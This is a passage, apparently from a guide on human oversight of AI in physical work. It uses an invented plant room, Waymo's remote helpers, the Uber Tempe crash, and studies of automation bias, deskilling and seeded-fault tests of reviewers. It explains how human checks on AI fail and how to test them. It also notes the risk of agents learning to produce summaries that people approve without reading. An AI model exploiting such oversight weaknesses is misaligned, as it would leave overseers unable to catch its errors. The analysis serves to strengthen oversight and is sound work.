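Lateness lowers h. If the operator arrives in time on six evenings out of ten, and corrects four mistakes out of five when on time, h is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, and the threshold rises from 1.25% to about 2.1%. If nobody could ever arrive in time, h is zero, no value of p makes the call worthwhile, and the heater needs a separate cut-out that works without a person.

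The time condition also sets the latest useful moment to call. In the plant room, mould may spread from a suspect batch within two days, the owner answers within a day, and the operator comes only between 8 and 9 in the morning. If the AI notices mould at 9:30 on Monday, the owner may reply at 9:30 on Tuesday, just after the operator has left. The operator then acts on Wednesday morning, about 47 hours after the AI noticed the mould, so the AI has no time to wait for a clearer photograph before calling.

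Another solution is to make sure nothing bad happens while the AI waits for an answer. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who remotely assist their driverless vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its safety requirements cover a request that nobody answers "for whatever reason". The truck should then make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

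Understanding is probably the easiest of the four steps to underestimate. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in 1995 with a simulated navigation task in which people chose routes with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. The amount of automation varied from none to full, and then the expert system failed. People who had been working with full automation took longer to make their next decision than people who had been working by hand.

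Endsley and Kiris also tested what people knew about the situation. People working under full automation had taken in the facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant. Those who kept some part in the decisions lost less of this understanding. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was the change from working through information to passively receiving it.

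This was a short laboratory task, and the people in it were sitting in front of the screen when the program failed. An operator called away from dinner has seen none of the evening's readings and may take longer to understand the problem, though having handled the plants that morning should help. If the message gives only the latest temperature, the operator has to work out the rest, so it helps to include when the temperature began to rise and what the AI has already tried.

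### How Waymo's remote helpers divide the work

Waymo's cars ask for help on a large scale from people who haven't been following events. The cars do their own physical work, so Waymo's experience is relevant to calling for help and much less to directing a person's physical work.

Waymo's reply to Markey, dated 17 February 2026, states that the software drives and that remote helpers don't watch the cars. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to whichever qualified helper is free. The requests range from whether the car is clean to how to get around an obstacle. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo claims that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before the helper answers. The car can also reject the helper's advice. A separate team in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing. In Santa Monica, one of the cars hit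 a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB records that a helper in Michigan contacted the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

Waymo has a tool that lets its American team prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but the team had used it only in training. Tesla, by contrast, told Markey that its helpers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

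Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, rejects Waymo's description in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026). He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its helper are acceptably safe together. The dispute is partly about the word "driver", since the helper in the school bus case touched no controls. But the car had stopped, and it moved off after the helper gave a wrong answer. The helper had taken over part of the analysis that the decision depended on.

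*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that the same case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is fair, because Waymo's car didn't ignore it. The report also raises the possibility that a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence was to blame. A slow connection seems unlikely, because the stop arms were still out when the car passed the bus. A missing licence also seems unlikely, because the helper was in Michigan and the helpers without US licences work in the Philippines.

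Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars for each helper. Some of those cars are parked or charging, so each helper covers fewer active cars than that. With 400,000 rides a week, each hour of a helper's time covers about 34 rides. These figures are from February and may be out of date, because Waymo has kept expanding. By August it was deploying cars to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

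All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people step in, so we don't know how busy the helpers are. Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds". It also reports that a signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a helper in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for helpers abroad. Markey's office emphasizes that difference of a tenth of a second, which matters much less to a car waiting at a junction than how long its request spends in a queue.

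On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a person a request to confirm that they may proceed. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog.

According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), the first signals failed at about noon without causing notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops involved dark signals, and after more than 96% of the stops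 the cars drove on by themselves.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. Its figure of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve fits the filing well. SFCTA also reports harm that the filing leaves out. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, and in one case city staff waited almost an hour for the company to respond. At a hearing in March, Waymo apologised but would not disclose the ratio of helpers to cars.

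Each request may have been sensible on its own, since a wrong move at a dark junction could kill somebody and a helper normally answers in seconds. But the formula treats calls as separate events, and the power cut made hundreds of cars uncertain for the same reason at the same time. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

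Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. Its fixes mostly reduce the number of calls. Staff now get an alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a whole area as having no power so that cars there need to send fewer requests. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and will make fewer cars available if necessary. In California, companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Digital Policy Alert dates the emergency-response provisions to 1 July 2026.

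A plant room can copy the idea of marking an area. If a power cut affects twelve shelves, the AI should send one message about the power and hold back the twelve lamp warnings. The software can group warnings that begin within a few minutes of one another and ask the operator about their common cause.

### What the message contains, and what happens if nobody answers

Zoox's helpers can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and also what the car intends to do next. An escalation message needs the same things, plus a deadline. For a suspect batch in the plant room, the AI could send the owner this:

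> **Should we keep batch 14 (shelf 2, 12 jars) or throw it away?** Please answer by 18:00 today, Tuesday, so that the operator can act tomorrow morning.
>
> Two jars have white patches on the gel. The patches first appeared in Monday's 10:00 photograph and are wider today. The operator wrote "fuzzy, both jars" at 8:30 today, before seeing any other opinion. Four photographs are attached.
>
> We don't know whether the other ten jars are clean. The camera shows only one side of them, and the operator has not yet turned them round.
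>
> The operator moved all 12 jars to the isolation box at 8:40 today.
>
> You could choose to:
> - throw away all 12
> - throw away the two with patches and keep the other ten isolated
> - keep all 12 isolated and look again on Thursday
> - do something else
>
> If there is no answer by 18:00, all 12 jars will stay in the isolation box and the deputy will get this message.

The decision comes first because the owner may read only the top of the message on a phone. The owner can see why the AI is calling from the part on what is not known, and may think of a better next step than any of the listed decisions, such as having the operator turn the other ten jars round. As with the operator's reports, the software holds back the AI's opinion until the owner has answered, to limit automation bias.

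A yes-or-no question takes less time to answer but can hide a mistake. The helper in the school bus case could reply "No" without describing what was in the picture. Asking "What is the bus doing, and are its stop arms out?" would have taken a few seconds longer, but the software could have compared the answer with the car's own view of the bus. The extra time is worthwhile when the decision is rare and a mistake could cause a large loss.

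The project team has to choose in advance what the AI does if nobody answers, and that depends on the decision. The AI should never treat silence as consent to something permanent, so the batch stays in its box. If a heater jams, though, the AI should switch off whatever it can and keep trying to reach people.

Designers should also consider what would happen if the fallback lasted for hours or if many cases used it at once. One car waiting ten seconds at a dark junction is being cautious, but dozens waiting there for several minutes block the street. Waymo's cars can pull over if they lose contact with the helpers, but the company says the trouble in December was a backlog of requests. The filing describes cars that stayed where they were until somebody answered. A fallback should therefore start when the deadline passes, whether or not the connection is working.

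An unanswered call should stay open as a single item with its original deadline, as a confirmed instruction does. If the AI sends a new message every ten minutes, the owner may come out of a meeting to find eight messages and have to work out whether they describe eight problems. The AI can instead add new readings to the same item and pass it to the next person on the list.

The software should also record how long each person took to answer. If the owner missed four of the last ten calls after 6 in the evening, h for an evening call is at most 0.6, even if the owner always makes the right decision after answering. The AI should then ask any question it can foresee earlier in the day, for example by asking at 3 in the afternoon about a batch that may need a decision overnight.

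## Why people stop checking what the AI decides

The chance that a person corrects a wrong choice, h, can fall close to zero even while an owner still answers every message within ten minutes. The person is then *rubber-stamping*, which means approving or carrying out the AI's decisions without a check that could find them wrong.

Suppose the AI in the invented plant room asks for 300 ml of water for a pot of basil whose roots are already standing in water. The operator pours it. There are at least four possible explanations:

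1. The operator couldn't see the error, because the surface of the soil was dry.
2. The operator had no time to look, with forty pots to water and a bus to catch at nine.
3. The AI had been right about the last 200 pots, so the operator had stopped feeling the soil.
4. The operator felt the wet soil but had no real power to say no. Nobody had answered their last three objections, and the owner pays for each completed job.

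All four cases leave the same record of one instruction carried out on time. But a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. A moisture probe at the bottom of the pot would help the first operator but not the fourth, who already knew.

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a similar list by three researchers for doctors who use medical AI. They argue that a doctor's judgement protects patients only if the doctor knows the system, has the time to assess its outputs and the authority to challenge them, and can intervene in practice. The third operator could meet all four conditions and still pour the water. Much of the experimental evidence concerns people in that position.

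### When doing the job is the approval

An approver in an office usually has to click something before a decision takes effect, but the operator in the plant room approves an instruction by pouring the water, and nothing records whether they thought about it first. Agreeing is also easier than disagreeing, because an operator who disagrees has to stop, describe the problem and leave the pot unwatered while waiting for a reply. A read-back helps little, because the operator can repeat "300 ml" correctly and then pour it into a waterlogged pot.

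In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) objected to using operators only to turn a computer's instructions into actions, because the computer could just as well operate a more reliable device. Someone building a small laboratory can answer that the more reliable device is a robot they can't afford. Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, their actions fit together less well, and they get no practice in thinking about the process.

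People may follow a machine even when they have reason to doubt it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot guided 26 people to a meeting room, and half of them saw it guide them badly on the way. When the researchers then set off a smoke alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke, all 26 followed the robot's directions to an exit they hadn't used before. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

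These people accepted the robot's decision by following it, and nobody asked whether they agreed. Past reliability is a poor explanation for this, because half of them had just watched the robot fail. They had little time, and they may have assumed that whoever put an emergency robot in the building had programmed it with the exit locations. Some may also have guessed that the fire was staged and that following the robot was therefore harmless. An operator can similarly assume that somebody competent must have checked an AI before putting it in charge.

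### Errors that following the AI keeps out of sight

An error can go unnoticed because no sensor or person is in the right place to detect it. It can also go unnoticed because the person follows the AI's recommendation and never sees what would have happened otherwise. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with two experiments, the first with 105 doctors and the second with 118.

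Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the doctor rated how well the drug worked for each class, from 0 to 100. The classification was worthless because both classes responded to the drug in the same way.

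| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of the drug | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

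In the first experiment, the average doctor withheld the drug from only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients. Three patients are too few to show how often such people recover by themselves, so following the AI removed most of the comparison that would have corrected the rating. But the doctors had other evidence against the classification. The average doctor gave the drug to about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 in the other class, and both groups recovered equally often. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, which was enough to suggest that the drug did very little.

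DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) blames "professional laziness" and says the patients in the second experiment did not heal. In fact, 70% of them recovered, which is probably why a useless drug looked effective. Vinas and colleagues are more careful, and accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable because the doctors knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the system was untested. In practice, doctors also have a patient's history to go on. This defence is stronger for the doctors' choice of whom to treat than for their ratings, which they gave after seeing all 60 results.

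In the first experiment, the researchers also asked the doctors how reliable they thought the AI was and what they thought of AI in general. Neither answer predicted how strongly the classification affected whom they treated. Operators who say they are sceptical of AI may therefore be influenced by it as much as those who admire it.

The same blind spot can easily occur in a plant room. If every pot of basil gets 300 ml and most of the basil does well, the AI and the operator will conclude that 300 ml is the right amount. Neither has seen how basil does on 200 ml, which might have worked just as well.

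### Too little time to look

An operator with 40 pots to water in an hour has 90 seconds for each. If pouring takes 60 seconds per pot and feeling the soil properly takes 45, the operator has time to check only 26 of them. The other 14 go unchecked however careful the operator is, so reminders to be vigilant won't help.

Projects often create this shortage themselves, because saving time is one of the reasons for using an AI. Spatola (2026) makes this point about government offices in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. An office may measure speed and output and treat human review as a safeguard, although the review slows the work. Under productivity targets, he argues, staff come to accept outputs routinely because questioning the system doesn't seem worth the effort. Too many requests also tire people, so their checks may get worse.

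An explanation from the AI saves time only if checking it is quicker than solving the original problem. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduced over-reliance when following them took less effort than doing the task unaided and when people had a reason to look closely. An operator can check "The tray has lost 600 g since Monday" in a few seconds by reading the scale, but checking three paragraphs about how mint loses water would save no time.

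### An AI that is usually right

People also miss errors that they could see and have time to find. Researchers describe two habits that contribute to this. *Complacency* is watching an automatic system less closely than it needs because it has worked well so far. For example, an operator might stop feeling the soil, and so lack the evidence needed to catch a mistake. *Automation bias* happens later, when an operator has that evidence but trusts the system's decision instead. They might feel that the soil is wet but decide that the AI must know better.

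Checking less is sometimes sensible, because a check can cost more than it saves. If the AI is wrong about one £10 basil plant in 100 and a check catches four in five of those errors, each check saves an average of 8p but takes two minutes of the operator's time, which costs 80p. For a shelf of cultures worth £400, the same check saves an average of £3.20, so it is worth doing. But an operator who has sensibly stopped checking the basil may also stop checking the cultures, or may still not check the basil after a new model has made the AI less accurate.

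An AI's good record on one task is also weak evidence of how well it will do another. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that leading AI systems excel at some difficult tasks but struggle with some that seem simpler, such as counting objects in an image. Someone who has watched an AI design a good nutrient recipe might not think to check its count of the pots on a tray.

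Bainbridge thought the problem was more fundamental than bad habits, writing that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". Engineers install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it does the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

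She added that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing them. An automatic system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, if a cracked pot leaks, an AI that waters by weight will keep requesting more water, and the weight will look normal until the crack gets too wide.

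Bainbridge argues from experience and other people's studies, not from a test of her own, and the half-hour limit on attention applies to people watching displays. An operator who handles plants for an hour each morning has more to keep them alert. The limit applies better to an overseer who reads "no action needed" every day for six months.

### Radiologists and heart sounds

Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions, as Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level got about 80% of the grades right. When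 it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

The experts resisted bad advice about twice as well as the beginners, but they still misread more than half of the images that came with it. The researchers planted the errors, and an AI that is wrong 12 times in 40 would be a poor one, so the percentages don't predict what happens in a clinic. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists working with a real AI caught more cancers than pairs working without one.

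In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI that starts out reliable gets worse. Their 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each person listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers said that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its answers by hand so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording.

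Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then change it. The researchers expected the second group to do better.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. At the start they did worse than the AI alone. Later they did better than the AI but worse than people did without it, as the second group's first answers showed. Those first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the participants hadn't become worse at hearing murmurs; many had heard correctly and then changed their minds.

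Answering first didn't improve the results overall. In the last ten cases, the people who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, while 18 did so when the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed.

A simple calculation suggests why people deferred to the AI. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds and believes that the AI is right about 96%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree, exactly one of them is right. On these figures, the AI is right and the doctor wrong in 0.96 × 0.20, or 19.2%, of all cases, and the reverse is true in 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2%. The doctor should therefore expect the AI to be right in six out of seven disagreements. But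 if the AI's real accuracy has fallen to 50%, the doctor is right in four out of five. A doctor who still believes the 96% figure will keep deferring to the AI when they should usually trust their own answer.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively offer a similar explanation. In the group that answered first, participants' confidence in their own answers dropped before their trust in the AI did, which suggests that people who kept disagreeing with the AI began to doubt what they heard. The experiment is limited because the AI's decline was fast and always came in the same order, the participants had no patient to examine, and the mismatched pictures make the last ten cases hard to interpret.

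An operator who writes the plant room's morning report before seeing the AI's view still makes an independent observation, but that observation may be lost if the operator can then revise the report to match the AI's view. In this experiment, the first answers were better than the revised ones, so the software should keep both versions of the report, and the overseer should look at the cases where they differ.

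### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The woman in the driver's seat had three weeks' training and had completed the same route 73 times with the car in control. Her job was to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency.

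Her phone was streaming a television programme. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her final long glance began about six seconds before the crash and ended about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data show that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes.

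The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict her path. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when hard braking could only soften a crash, and to rely on the driver instead. The warning sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

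Earlier in the same trip, the system had warned the driver that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later, so she could evidently respond to a clear signal. A fifth of a second was too short for her to react, so she could only have helped by watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation.

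Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The automatic braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The real result might have been worse, because Volvo was testing its own system and assumed perfect sensors.

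The other protection was a second person in the car. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut back to one safety driver less than five months before the crash, while a competitor, Cruise, still used two. The NTSB found that the cut gave the remaining driver more to do and removed someone who might have noticed what she missed. Uber also had a camera pointing at the driver but rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

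The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. But the circumstances also made it easier to get away with watching a television programme at work, because nothing had gone wrong for 73 trips and nobody looked at the recordings. The plant-room equivalent of Uber's decision would be removing the heater's independent cut-out because an overseer is watching the temperature. Each remaining check would then have to work every time, and the overseer would have more reason to be bored.

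### When saying no changes nothing

Experiments provide less evidence about the fourth cause, because participants can usually overrule the AI without consequences. At work, disagreeing may mean falling behind, annoying a manager or doing the job twice. Spatola argues that a right to override the system has to work in practice. In London, the builder could end a dispute over the heater by stopping Claude. A paid assistant probably couldn't, and might not try again after failing once.

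Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual control. She explained their attitude by the importance of skill, since people who know they can take over are in a better position than people who have the responsibility without the ability. She doesn't report whether the operators controlled the process any better than the machine did.

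An operator's lack of power to refuse instructions can also look like automation bias. If an operator carries out 200 instructions in a row, the owner may conclude that the operator trusts the AI too much, even if the operator disagreed with ten of them and saw no point in saying so. Asking the operator privately which instructions they would have changed is a quick way to find out. Protecting a person who refuses depends on who has authority and who gets blamed as much as on attention.

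### Skills that fade

An operator who could once have caught an error may lose the ability. Bainbridge wrote that when people have to take over from a machine, their physical skills have deteriorated without use, and so has knowledge they seldom have to recall. She also worried that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, which the next generation would never do. A reliable system makes the problem worse because it gives people few chances to practise, so the most successful automated systems may, she argued, need the largest investment in training.

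The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

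That is a large drop, but the study doesn't prove that the AI caused it. Nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer growths. The centres also did more colonoscopies in the second period (about 1,380, including those that used the AI, compared with 795), and busier doctors may find fewer growths. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something on the screen, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

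This result has to be weighed against the benefit of the AI when it works. Knowable Magazine reports that, in an analysis of 43 clinical trials, colonoscopies with AI detected more growths than conventional ones. A hospital that always has the AI available might therefore still detect more growths even if its doctors become less skilled at working without it. That decline in skill would matter when the AI fails or makes a mistake.

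The study also weakens the idea that people who keep doing a job by hand will keep noticing what matters. These doctors handled the instrument themselves in every examination, but the AI had taken over part of the looking, and that is the skill that seems to have got worse. If so, an operator who waters pots by hand will stay good at noticing light pots and curled leaves only if the AI doesn't routinely point them out first.

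### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the people who build AI agents are making all this worse. An agent in their sense is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, such as writing and running software. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Agents make mistakes that testing beforehand can't rule out, so developers and regulators rely on a person to supervise them.
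2. That person is usually the user, who is trying to get a job done and has to judge the agent's plans and approve its actions at the same time.
3. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can review them, so the user starts approving without looking closely.
4. Relying on the agent also wears away the attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the work that supervision needs.
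5. Developers may then use those careless approvals to train the next version, which will learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that people approve even more readily.

They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They want developers and employers to treat the needs of the person supervising as seriously as the agent's abilities.

The second step fits the operator in a plant room well, because the operator does the AI's physical work while also meant to be overseeing it. The third step fits less well, because an AI that gives a person eight jobs a morning isn't producing more than they can read. The fifth step is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop. A small project doesn't train its own model, but it can create a weaker version of the loop. If the AI's notes record "operator accepted 40 instructions without objection" and the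 AI treats this as evidence that the instructions were good, it becomes more confident because the operator said nothing.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and the evidence for it is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of workers and students, early brain measurements of people writing essays with AI, and developers' own accounts of struggling to pay attention, but they ran no experiment of their own. Much of this evidence concerns people who let an AI do a task for them, which could weaken their skills whether or not anyone asks them to supervise it. The effect attributed to oversight in the slogan may therefore come mostly from use, although the two are hard to separate when the user is also the overseer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers who use agents, notes that most research on oversight has looked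 at conventional AI, so direct evidence about agents is still scarce.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and expects permission. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, but this point is weaker, because people sometimes adapt quickly to a tool that keeps changing.

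The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that users rarely study explanations, and that a better display won't make up for a user being tired or not knowing the work. The third objection is that well-aligned AI won't need supervision. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that training an AI on people's preferences won't produce one if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers to accurate ones.

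### When people do catch errors

Despite these findings, people can still catch some of an AI's mistakes. In the last ten cases of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was always wrong, so participants had to reject its advice to answer correctly. They did this 58% of the time, even though the researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate. They would have done better without the AI, but they were still judging the cases for themselves.

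People did much better in some of the physical projects. The café staff in Stockholm objected to the plan for the eggs, and the London builder questioned the 497 readings. In both cases they had information that didn't come from the AI, had time to think about it and knew the work well enough to see that something was wrong. These are only anecdotes, and people are more likely to report the mistakes they caught than the ones they missed.

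*Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system*, a study of software that scores sleep recordings, gives a similar example. A faulty export labelled a recording in microvolts when the values were in volts, a millionfold error that the AI didn't recognise. The researchers write that an expert would easily have caught it. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, because catching the error doesn't require the fine judgements that the AI might make better than a person. An operator can probably catch mistakes of this kind too. For example, a person needs no horticultural training to reject an instruction to pour 300 litres into a flowerpot.

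The experiments fit the same pattern, though none of them varied information, time and practice separately. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the least experienced. The doctors in the invented-drug experiments knew nothing about the disease and failed badly. Time alone isn't enough, since the people listening to heart sounds could replay each recording as often as they liked. People may also need practice at doubting the AI. The drug study's lead author told DHInsights that training in critical thinking has reduced the kind of false belief the doctors formed, although her experiments didn't test such training.

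Making people more suspicious of everything the AI recommends would cause other mistakes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes doctors who often dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their first impression, and accept wrong ones that agree with it. In the plant room, an operator who distrusts the AI might withhold water that the basil needs. People do better when they can tell good instructions from bad ones, and even one person's ability to do this varies from task to task.

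With the basil, the operator has a few seconds to put a finger in the soil and soon learns what wet soil feels like. A beginner with a jar of plant cultures has plenty of time to turn it round in their hands, but may have seen the difference between mould and harmless residue only in examples the AI picked out.

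## Testing whether human approval still works

An owner who wants to know whether anyone still checks the AI's decisions will probably look first at the approval rate, the share of decisions that the operator or approver lets through. The rate is easy to measure, but it could be high because the AI is excellent or because the person never looks.

### What a 99% approval rate can hide

Suppose the AI makes 1,000 decisions and 20 of them are wrong. The person rejects ten, and four of those rejections are right.

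| | AI was wrong | AI was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Person approved | 16 | 974 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The approval rate is 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. The *catch rate*, the share of wrong decisions that the person stopped, is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The needless rejections matter too, because somebody who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but stop the work. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sorts airport screeners' decisions into the same four groups.

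The approval rate would also be 99% if the AI had made only ten mistakes and the person had caught them all. It would be the same if the person had rejected ten decisions at random, which would have stopped an average of 0.2 of the 20 errors. The person in the table did much better than chance, so they were evidently paying some attention, but 16 of the 20 errors still took effect.

The approval rate is more informative if the project knows roughly how often the AI is wrong. With ten rejections and 20 errors, the catch rate here was at most 50%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI systems that write and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. That is fair over a long enough period, but with an error rate of 2%, there is a 36% chance that 50 decisions contain no errors. It takes about 150 decisions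 to be 95% sure that at least one contains an error.

In real work, nobody has the figure of 20, because an error that the person missed usually looks the same in the record as a correct decision.

### Choosing errors to plant

A *seeded fault* is a known error placed among real cases to measure how often a checker catches errors. Neely (2026) writes in *A human in the loop is not a control* that "a review step that nobody has tested is a signature", and recommends seeded faults to any executive who relies on human review.

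*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a tidy way to do it. An AI reviewer checks short drafts about three companies' quarterly results, and each draft contains either no error or one wrong figure of a known kind. The reviewer can look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so the number of lookups shows how hard it checked. These results don't show how people would do, but the kinds of error carry over well to the invented plant room:

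| Error in the company drafts | Similar error in a watering instruction |
|---|---|
| Figure from an earlier period | An amount based on last week's weight |
| Year-to-date figure | The week's total given as today's amount |
| Another company's figure | Tray A's amount on the instruction for tray B |
| Transposed digits | 210 ml instead of 120 ml |
| Wrong numerator in a ratio | The amount for the whole tray given as the amount per pot |

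The AI's own past mistakes are the best source of faults for the test. Each fault has to be one the person could find with the information and time they normally have. If finding it would take a moisture probe they don't have, missing it reflects the lack of equipment rather than how well they check requests. The faults should also vary in difficulty, because an operator who catches every request for 300 litres may still miss a request for 300 ml that should have been 200 ml.

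Someone other than the checker should choose the faults used in the test. A person working alone could write 50 faults in advance and have a program pick when to use each one, though they would recognise some.

### Keeping the test harmless

In an office, software can cancel a seeded fault after somebody approves it. In the plant room, the person approves by pouring the water, so a missed fault could drown the basil. A good basic rule is to falsify the message and leave the plants, sensors and safety devices alone.

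The operator receives the false amount, feels the soil, looks at the tray and reads the details back. The software then replies with either "go ahead" or "stop, this was a test, and the correct amount is 120 ml". The reply has to come after the last check the operator is supposed to make, or the software will record a miss for an error the operator was about to find. If no reply arrives, the operator doesn't pour. The drawback is that genuine instructions have to wait for a reply too.

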